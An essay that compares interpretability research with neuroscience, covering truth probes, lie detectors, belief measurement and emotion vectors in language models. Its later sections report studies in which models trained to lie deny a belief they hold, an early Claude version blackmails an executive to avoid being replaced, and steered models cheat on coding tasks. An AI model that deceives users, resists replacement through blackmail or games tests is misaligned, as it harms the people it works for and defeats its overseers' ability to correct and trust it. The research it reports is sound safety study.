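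In both brains and networks, a single unit is often the wrong place to look for a concept. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that a network's neurons need not map one-to-one onto the properties it represents. This supports the analogy for single units, but it leaves open whether there is a direction for fear in the network's activation space. It is also uncertain how much large networks rely on superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks but left unclear what would carry over to real ones.

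### Looking for Donkey Kong in a chip

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer in advance, so they cannot easily check whether their methods would find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and does the required arithmetic on numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its main transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The games stood in for an animal's behaviours.

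They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of another 186 stopped only one. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and none is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to infer that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is a Donkey Kong transistor. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* adds that disabling parts one at a time can mislead in any system whose parts depend on one another. For example, if two parts can each cover for the other, removing either one alone has no effect, so both look useless.

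Jonas and Kording's other methods had mixed results:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types, including some that store information | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | Those transistors have no direct connection with brightness |
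| Average the activity in small areas | Rhythms that differ between areas | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one area's activity from another's past | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | This is true, but the accumulator also affects the registers, which the method missed in Pitfall |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

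None of the methods revealed the sequence of fetching, decoding and calculating. Jonas and Kording think they would have done better with a theory to guide them, since someone who knows that chips contain adders can look for one.

The chip is also a second counterexample to the rule that good descriptions of behaviour name internal parts. "It is running Donkey Kong" is true and useful, but it is true because of the program in memory, and no part of the chip is specific to that game. The chip does have well-defined parts, but they match the engineer's vocabulary instead of the player's. A system that doesn't fit one set of categories may therefore fit another very well.

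### Is a chip a fair test?

Many neuroscientists doubt that a microprocessor can stand in for a brain. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes one of them, Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Another, Anthony Zador, largely agreed with Jonas and Kording that current methods might never reveal how the brain computes.

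Jonas and Kording accept that the differences are large, but they argue that many of them make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it behaves the same way every time. This reply works only if the chip is also easier to study with the particular methods they used, and there is reason to think it isn't. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, explains that engineers design the layers of a computer separately, so someone who designs transistors doesn't have to think about video games. It contrasts this with learning, which adjusts the parts of a brain or network according to how well the whole performs. That may tie internal states more closely to the surroundings and to behaviour, which would explain why researchers can erase particular memories in animals and steer language models.

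The blogger offers this as a guess. If it is right, learning both strengthens and weakens the analogy. It makes artificial networks more like brains than like chips, but it also gives us a reason to expect some of their internal patterns to match things we can recognise from outside.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes trained networks as a better test for neuroscience's methods. The networks' units combine weighted inputs in parallel, roughly as neurons do, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. As with brains, nobody knows beforehand how a trained network works, so knowing the right answer can't bias the researcher.

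However, predicting brain activity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a language model trained only on text that could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. The model had information about word length, and longer written words tend to have more sounds when spoken. When Toneva's team disrupted that information, the model could no longer predict the activity. The team recognized that the predictions depended on word length because they already understood the auditory cortex fairly well. The areas involved in belief or planning are not as well understood.

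### Complete access

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the ways in which artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, and repeat the recordings on the unchanged network. They know the strength of every connection, and can switch off any unit or set it to any value. Different laboratories can study the same unit in a shared network, whereas neuroscientists who study different animals never see the same neuron. Some image networks are also small enough to study unit by unit. InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct units for early vision, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex.

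These advantages weaken one version of the analogy. Neuroscientists' failure to find a neat pattern for fear may be partly due to their instruments, so it doesn't mean that interpretability researchers will fail too. But if learning has organised a network in a way that cuts across psychological categories, recording every unit will not change that. Jonas and Kording had complete access to their chip and still missed how it worked. Lindsay likewise argues that recording technology was never the only obstacle in neuroscience.

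### Learning from text about minds

A more important difference is that language models learn from text that people wrote, and people often write about what others believe, want and fear. Suppose a story says that a woman alone at home hears the stairs creak and reaches for something. A model that keeps track of her fear will be better at predicting that the next words are "the phone" rather than "the biscuits". Training therefore directly encourages the model to represent fear. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference, quotes the Anthropic team that studied emotion patterns in Claude as presuming that models trained on human text also learn concepts like hunger and fatigue.

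Brains and language models developed under different pressures. Animals were escaping predators long before anyone had a word for fear, and evolution did not reward brains for matching psychologists' categories. A language model, however, learns to predict text that includes psychologists' words. Evidence that the brain is not organized around a psychological category is therefore a poor guide to whether a language model will represent that category.

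Text can shape a network's categories without naming them. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, report that language models represent the nested structure of sentences in ways that carry over from one language to another. Few sentences mention their own grammar, but a model that learns the grammar predicts them better. Futrell and Mahowald think anyone explaining how a model handles language will have to use linguists' concepts or reinvent them, though they accept that models sometimes get the structure wrong. Beliefs and desires may organise stories and conversations in a similar way.

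All this is a reason to expect a model to represent fear as a subject, which is different from having its own processing divided along psychological lines. A model trained on psychology textbooks may well have a feature for working memory without having a component that functions as working memory. The brain analogy still applies to the model's own processing. The difference is smaller if, as the persona selection model proposes, a language model answers by playing a character it has learned from text, because a concept used to describe characters could then also guide what the model does.

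Unlike a language model, a network trained by playing chess against itself learns from positions, moves and results, and nobody tells it about threats or plans. Training favors representing the safety of the king only if doing so helps the network win, and the network may rely on distinctions that no player has named. The special reason to expect human concepts in a language model is missing here, so the original argument still applies.

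### Borrowing methods from neuroscience

The analogy between brains and artificial networks may be close enough for the same methods to work on both, even if it is imperfect. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) propose applying Marr's three levels to artificial networks, and use deception as an example. At the computational level, researchers would define lying for an AI system and identify what it achieves. At the algorithmic level, they would find out how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they would look for the units or layers that do this. He, Achterberg and colleagues observe that most interpretability research has started with the implementation level and that the computational level has had the least attention. This is risky because if researchers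 train a probe for deception before defining deception, the probe will detect whatever distinguishes their examples, which may not be deception.

Davies and Khakzar see interpretability as a change in AI research similar to an earlier one in psychology. In the 1950s, many psychologists tried to explain behaviour purely in terms of stimulus and response. They turned to studying mental representations partly because stimulus and response could not account for how people learn languages or hold things in working memory. The parallel is a good reason to look inside networks, but it doesn't mean we will find the representations psychologists found useful for people.

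Lindsay proposes a stricter approach, in which researchers would apply a method to a network, use the result to form a hypothesis about how the network works, and then test the hypothesis with a new experiment. They would stop using a method that kept producing plausible explanations but wrong predictions. One method, long popular in neuroscience, is to treat a cell's strong preference for one kind of stimulus as a sign that the cell matters for processing that stimulus. But according to Lindsay, studies of artificial networks have found that such preferences matter much less to performance than expected, and sometimes go with worse performance.

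## Do language models have beliefs that can be found inside them?

A belief is harder to find than a unit that responds most to one kind of stimulus, because a belief combines a proposition with an attitude toward it. Researchers can't identify either one from a list of active concepts, such as "kill" and "humans". Chalmers therefore wants them to recover both together from a network's computations, a project he calls propositional interpretability.

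### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second program would use facts about an AI system's computations to list its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests listing only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones. Ideally the log would also record which attitudes led to which others.

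Existing methods can do some of this. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers found the layer that mattered most when the language model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they altered that layer to make the model answer "Rome", it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. This looks like a changed belief, but a person who thought the tower was in Rome would probably also complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and the altered model did not.

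Chalmers also describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together the probes can recover a whole proposition, such as "Greg lives in Italy", rather than a loose collection of concepts. The method handles only the kinds of proposition the researchers prepared for, and it recovers what a model takes to be true but not its goals. Researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe. They can look up whether a sentence is true, but they have no independent list of a model's goals.

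Chalmers agrees with Churchland that the ordinary terms "belief" and "desire" are crude, and expects researchers to replace them with what he calls generalised propositional attitudes. A thermostat has such attitudes because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, although few people would say that it believes or wants anything. With this looser notion, researchers can study a system's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. But if a thermostat has these attitudes, saying that a language model has them too tells us little, so we need stricter conditions to learn something interesting.

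### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief. They first explain why the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on language models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts. Under one scheme, a person who announces probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone whose real credence is 0.7 can expect 79 cents for announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain, so the scheme rewards honest reports. A language model cannot receive the money and might not care about it, but researchers can inspect and change all its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, which would mark some statements as true and others as false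 and help determine what the model writes.

Their first condition is accuracy. When researchers decode the representation, the results should mostly be right on questions the model ought to know the answer to. True beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong could not do that. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, which share properties other than truth. Most are easy to verify online, for example, and most Westerners believe them. A probe could detect one of these properties instead of truth.

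The second condition is coherence. If a representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it must mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also treat paraphrases alike and work for sentences joined by "and". Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. Coherence is not unique to beliefs, however, since what is true in a novel can also be perfectly consistent.

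Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across topics. If it holds, researchers who have tested a probe on the locations of cities can also use it to find out what a model believes about a job applicant. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model that represented truth differently for every topic would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers wouldn't know where in the model to find them.

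The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as a believer relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, it should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. Use is hard to test in general because a belief's effects depend on the believer's aims. A model trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will write different things.

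All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may not meet them. But they reject one popular argument for ruling out beliefs in advance, that a language model only predicts the next word. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, not for tracking the truth, but people still track the truth some of the time because it helps them leave descendants.

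### The search for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs to track truth even to predict text. A writer who has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while one who has written "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to go on to the other planets.

Azaria and Mitchell looked for this information using 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a small network on five of these topics to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations, then tested it on the sixth. The network's average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2-7b. For OPT, accuracy ranged from about 81% on cities and companies to about 61% on animals. When they gave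 OPT a few labelled examples and asked it directly, it was right only about 54% of the time, so its activations contained information that its answers did not reveal.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added the word "not" to the statements. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on scientific facts at the three layers they tried, counted back from the end of the model.

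| Test | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated sentences | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated sentences, after training on negations about companies | 53% | 57% | 60% |

About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The classifier did worse, which suggests it had learned something that correlates with truth in ordinary sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. It didn't simply ignore the word "not", or it would have scored about 18%. Its accuracy was still poor when the training data included the ordinary versions of the test sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies. But those 550 were added to some 16,000 other sentences, so the result doesn't rule out that a classifier could learn to handle negation.

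Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested what such a classifier might be detecting. A model may represent how closely the things in a sentence are associated, as Beijing and China are, as well as whether the sentence is true. In an invented example, a model records each of these as 1 or −1:

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
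| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |

Subtracting the false statement from the true one gives (2, 2) for the ordinary pair and (2, −2) for the negated pair. These directions are perpendicular, so a probe that uses (2, 2) scores both negated statements 0 and cannot distinguish them. If the model recorded association as 2 or −2, the direction from the ordinary pair would be (2, 4). "Paris is not in France" would then score 6 and "Paris is not in Japan" −6, so the probe would get both wrong. Averaging the two true statements, however, gives (1, 0), and averaging the two false ones gives (−1, 0). The difference between these averages is (2, 0), a direction that measures only truth.

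Marks and Tegmark found patterns like these in Meta's LLaMA 2 models. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, as well as negations and combinations of such statements. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions in the model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), but along a shared direction in the model with 70 billion. In the smaller model, the directions for city statements and their negations started out opposite, became perpendicular in later layers and then lined up. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models have a more general representation of truth.

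They also checked that the models weren't just separating likely sentences from unlikely ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Among the negated city statements, truth correlated at −0.63 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text, so a probe for likely text would do badly on these statements.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model used the information by giving it the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asking whether it was true. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Activations at the end of the statement strongly influenced the answer, and in further experiments they made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence of use than any probe could provide. But the task was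 to label statements, so the results don't show whether the same direction also guides a model when it recommends an umbrella.

Bürger and colleagues, in *Truth is Universal*, then described the representation of truth with two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and the other reverses when a statement is negated, as association does in the example. Their classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. These results largely remove the objection about negation. A person also knows that Paris and France go together when judging that "Paris is not in France" is false, so the second direction doesn't mean that the model has two kinds of truth.

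Two papers report other failures of uniformity. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) treats negation as already dealt with and examines difficulties that arise in conversations. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested classifiers, including Azaria and Mitchell's, on altered versions of statements and concluded that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. If that is right, a probe can be very accurate on familiar sentences and still be a poor guide to what a model would treat as true when the same fact appears in an unfamiliar form.

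### Lie detectors in 2026

A direction that separates textbook facts from errors is not enough to detect lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute define a lie as a false statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. Researchers often test lie detectors on models trained to say false things. But a model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting.

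They therefore trained 13 models that reveal a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One had learned that its user was female. When the user asked for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", it reasoned that the user was a woman and used the feminine "contente". When she asked whether it believed she was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and answered that it had no information. The belief affected the translation, a task unrelated to the denial, which is roughly what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use.

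Cooney and colleagues tried four lie detectors: a second language model that read the written reasoning, a method that used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, and two probes. Across 31 models that researchers had only instructed or pressured to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The probes and the probability method did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie. Their typical balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Guessing scores 0.50.

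The detector that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning. They acknowledge that this kind of selection is hard to avoid. To test a lie detector, researchers must already know what a model believes, and finding that out is a form of lie detection.

They conclude that current detectors cannot justify a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%". The detectors could still help auditors decide where to look more closely. The models may also have represented the user's sex internally even though the probes failed. The probes looked for signs of lying, and a model might represent the fact clearly without any common signal that marks its denials as lies.

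### Believing or merely accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that a future probe might meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still not have found a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. For example, a woman with a flight to catch may believe that her train will be on time but accept that it will be late, and so take an earlier one. What she accepts guides her actions and fits with her other plans, much as a belief would.

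Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. If the woman had no flight to catch, she would go back to relying on the timetable, even though she had learned nothing new about the trains. A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false has no examples that would separate belief from acceptance. Language models may well accept things in this way, since users constantly ask them to assume something or play a part. Cooney and colleagues raise a related worry about their own prompts, which is that a model told to play a role might sincerely adopt the false belief and so would not be lying.

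Friedman and Duede's other alternative is that a model's beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. People's beliefs are sometimes fragmented too. A man may be able to type his password but not recite it, and it is unclear whether he simply "knows" it. A probe tested in one kind of context would find one fragment and might miss the rest.

These objections count more against the datasets researchers have used than against looking inside models. An experimenter could give a model the same evidence about a bridge and vary only how many people will cross it. If the reading on the truth direction changed with the number of people, the model would be accepting rather than believing, whereas a reading that changed only with the evidence would look like belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing such a dataset is a research task in itself, but they don't show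 that it is impossible.

Behaviour is also ambiguous if researchers observe it in only one setting. The woman who takes the early train behaves like someone who believes that the later one will be delayed. To distinguish the two, an observer has to see what she does when the stakes change, and Friedman and Duede recommend this kind of varied observation. Researchers can vary the context and record the activations in the same experiment, so they don't have to choose strictly between studying behaviour and studying internals. The objection does make the word "belief" hard to justify for current probes, which measure something closer to "the model treats this as true here".

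### Desires and intentions

Researchers have done much less work on desires. Friedman and Duede describe a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who think a system desires something if it has enough of the features typical of desire. These include tendencies to do what it believes will bring the thing about, to pay attention to information about it, and to take pleasure in seeming to have it. Some of these features might show up in a model's activations, but others, such as how it chooses between options, are easier to observe from outside.

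A model's behaviour alone does not reveal its desires. If a model recommends a failing company's shares, it may want to help the user but falsely believe the company is sound, or it may know the company is failing and want the user to lose money. Investigators need independent evidence of what the model believes before they can infer what it wants, so a reliable truth probe would help them find desires as well as beliefs.

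Intentions have received more detailed attention. Friedman and Duede discuss work by Williams, who considers two kinds of internal pattern as candidates for intentions. Function vectors represent a task that a model has picked up from a few examples in its prompt, and cause the model to perform it. Output features raise or lower the probability of particular words. Williams finds that both can represent abstract content, influence what the model does, and concern words at least ten tokens ahead.

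Williams is less sure that these patterns involve commitment. A person who intends to do something normally stops deliberating about the alternatives. But when Claude is writing a rhyming couplet and has settled on "hat" to end the line, a rejected rhyme such as "cat" can still influence how it completes the line. Williams concludes that if these patterns are intentions, they are so in a different sense from ours. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and choose ways of carrying out plan A that leave it open. That is a fair point about people, but it makes commitment harder to test for, because the influence of a rejected word would no longer be evidence against an intention.

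### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, study a model's behavior rather than its internals. They ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do, which is the test that interpretationists like Dennett propose. They reason that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should account for its answers to many different questions about it.

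They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, a model read a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the unknown was whether a certain player was one. In the scientific cases, it read about two versions of a survey experiment, and the unknown was which would produce the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions about every case to each of nine models. For the patients, they were:

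| Kind of question | Number | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Give the probability of disease as a number from 0 to 1 |
| Five-way judgement | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or choose a range of probabilities |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
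| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that pays 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Decide on screening when missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as an unnecessary test |

The last three kinds match one another. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of disease is above 1/(r + 1). When the win is 4 points, that probability is 20%, which is also one of the thresholds. A model that acts consistently on its belief should therefore give the same answer in all three versions.

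Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no question, they related z to the probability P that the model says yes:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = α + β ln[z/(1 − z)]

The values of α and β depend only on the question, and z depends only on the case. Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because a single number could encode any set of answers if the formula were flexible enough, much as a complicated enough mapping can match any algorithm to a network.

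A large β makes the model act almost as if it had a sharp threshold. If the threshold is 20% and z is 0.3, the formula gives a 75% chance of "yes" with a β of 2 and more than 99% with a β of 10. Smolin and Wilder found weak, noisy relationships in the less capable models and something close to a sharp threshold in the strongest.

They fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three questions about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the formula put two cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and accounted for between 60% and 90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more complicated curves, made no noticeable difference.

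Predictions for the strongest models also held up in new circumstances. When Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two of the three matching kinds of question and applied it to the third, or estimated it from two domains and applied it to the remaining one, it still accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. Accuracy dropped considerably for the weaker models. The probability at which these models accepted a bet was often higher than the probability at which they made the equivalent decision. The strongest models showed hardly any such difference, and for the best of them, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

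This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for describing how capable models behave, at least when they face a single decision about a yes-or-no question. It also resolves part of Friedman and Duede's worry. If a model merely accepted that a patient was ill whenever missing a case would have serious consequences, the same z would not predict its decisions so well as those consequences varied. The experiment is weaker evidence about long tasks, in which a model might gradually lose track of what it had concluded.

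It also doesn't locate a belief inside the model, because Smolin and Wilder calculated z from the answers without examining any activations. If 16 good doctors read the same patient's file and each answered a different question, their answers would also fit a single number fairly well, because they would all be responding to the same evidence. But no single doctor would hold a belief that produced all 16 answers. A language model likewise starts afresh with each question, so it could work out each answer from the file in a different way.

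In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without stating a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The degree of belief therefore belongs partly to a particular run of the model, not only to its weights. It passes from the reasoning to the answer partly through the written text, which anyone can read without a probe.

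Smolin and Wilder's method gives interpretability researchers a more precise target than "truth", though the two do not try to settle whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. Researchers could train a probe to predict z for a new patient, then steer the model along the direction the probe finds. If that direction represented the model's belief, steering should change the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions together, by the amounts the formula predicts. If only the stated probability changed, the researchers would have found the part of the model that reports a number rather than the belief itself.

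## Do language models represent emotions and character in human terms?

People use emotions and character, as well as beliefs, to predict what others will do. A desperate man may do things he would never do when calm, even if his beliefs are the same. Sofroniew and colleagues found the fear pattern and others like it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tested whether such patterns change what the model does.

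### From stories to vectors

The model's 1,200 stories for each emotion covered 100 topics, such as a traveller whose delayed flight makes them miss an important event. The model had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances, without using the emotion word or any direct synonym. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a vector for that emotion. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

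Such a vector can pick up other differences between the stories. If the angry stories contain more dialogue than the sad ones, for example, the vector for anger will partly measure dialogue. The team therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the directions along which these varied most, and took enough of them to cover half the variation. They removed each of these directions from every emotion vector. If u is a direction of length one and v is an emotion vector, the corrected vector is:

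v′ = v − (v·u)u

The invented fear vector from earlier was (0, 2, −1). If neutral texts differ mainly in the third number, which rises with the amount of dialogue, then u is (0, 0, 1), v·u is −1, and the corrected vector is (0, 2, 0). An activation of (1, 1, 4), which used to score −2, now scores 2, because dialogue no longer lowers the fear score. But the correction can only remove what varies in neutral text. Danger hardly varies there, so a fear vector that partly measures danger would still measure it after the correction.

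### Preferences and misconduct

To find out whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the team described 64 activities and asked the model to choose between each pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, like a chess player's rating. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

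An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with how active the "blissful" vector was on its description, and at −0.74 with the "hostile" vector. The team then steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would be chosen 77% of the time after a gain of 212, and 15% of the time after a loss of 303. Across the 35 vectors the team tried, a vector's original correlation with preference closely predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85).

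These results are good evidence that the model uses something the vectors measure, but that something could simply be how good or bad an activity seems. "Blissful" and "hostile" differ in pleasantness as well as in the other features that make each a particular emotion.

The experiments on misconduct show more specific differences between emotions. In one fictional test, the model works as a company's AI assistant and learns from emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The test used an early version of the model because the final version recognised the test too often. The early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while adding "calm" reduced it to zero. In programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the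 team suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they added it.

The model seems to make finer distinctions than good against bad, and people would recognise several of them. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so pleasantness cannot explain these effects. Adding tension doesn't explain them either, because desperation and nervousness are both tense and unpleasant, but blackmail became more common when the team added desperation and when they removed nervousness. Without nervousness, the model expressed few moral doubts. With strong anger, it told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

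Steering the model by adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more likely to go along with users' implausible claims, and removing them made it harsher towards users. Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning that the model's internal representations of emotion concepts lead it to write and behave as a person with the emotion might.

### How the emotions are arranged

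Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, from calm to intense. Sofroniew and colleagues found the directions along which their 171 vectors differed most. The first accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, positions along the first direction correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and positions along the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

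A similar arrangement exists in other models. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, made emotion vectors from labelled Reddit comments for Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. In all three models, they found a valence direction and an arousal direction that reproduced the model's own ratings of the emotion words, and the emotions formed a rough circle, as in a well-known psychological theory. Because they had fitted the directions to those ratings, they also tested them on 44,728 other words that people had rated. In Llama, the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends more on context, which a single word does not supply.

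The similarity to human ratings is less impressive than it looks, because Sofroniew and colleagues expected it and say that a much simpler program might arrange the emotion words in the same way. The two main directions also leave 59% of the variation in Claude's vectors unexplained.

### Differences from human emotion

Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the text at hand, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. In one test, a user wrote that ten years of marriage had been either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the late layers, the "happy" vector was more active during the party description in the good version, but most of that difference soon faded. It became large again just before the model's reply, when the state of the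 marriage mattered for what to write.

The team looked for a more lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions, sometimes while hiding it or talking about something else. Its accuracy was 71% to 83% in four of the five kinds of dialogue and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with 7% for guessing. But when the team ran the classifier on ordinary documents, the passages that scored highest had little emotional content. The team concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

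Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong requirement for such a system, because the network can retrieve a character's emotions from earlier text. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict its behaviour, but it also means that "sad" describes something different in Claude than in a person.

A human emotion also belongs to a particular person, but the emotion vectors that the team found in dialogues were not tied to the Assistant. One set represented the emotion of whoever was speaking, and another, nearly perpendicular set represented the emotion of the other party. The same vectors worked when the speaker was the user, and when the team renamed the two parties "Person 1" and "Person 2". A person can understand a friend's fear, but does not normally use the same states to represent the friend's fear and their own on an equal footing.

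Some theories hold that emotions are fundamentally bodily states, and a language model has no racing heart or stress hormones. Sofroniew and colleagues distinguish the concept of an emotion, the behaviour that expresses it, its basis in the brain, its effects on the body, and the experience of having it. Their experiments concern the first two. Even the blackmail results are not evidence that the model experiences emotion, because a network could use the concept of desperation to predict what a desperate character would do without anything feeling desperate.

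### Are these the model's own divisions?

The team took its categories from a list of English words, so finding a vector for each word doesn't show that the network itself divides things into those categories. Showing that would require evidence that the vectors capture more than vocabulary, that similar groups appear when nobody supplies the labels, and that the network's behaviour changes at the boundaries between those groups.

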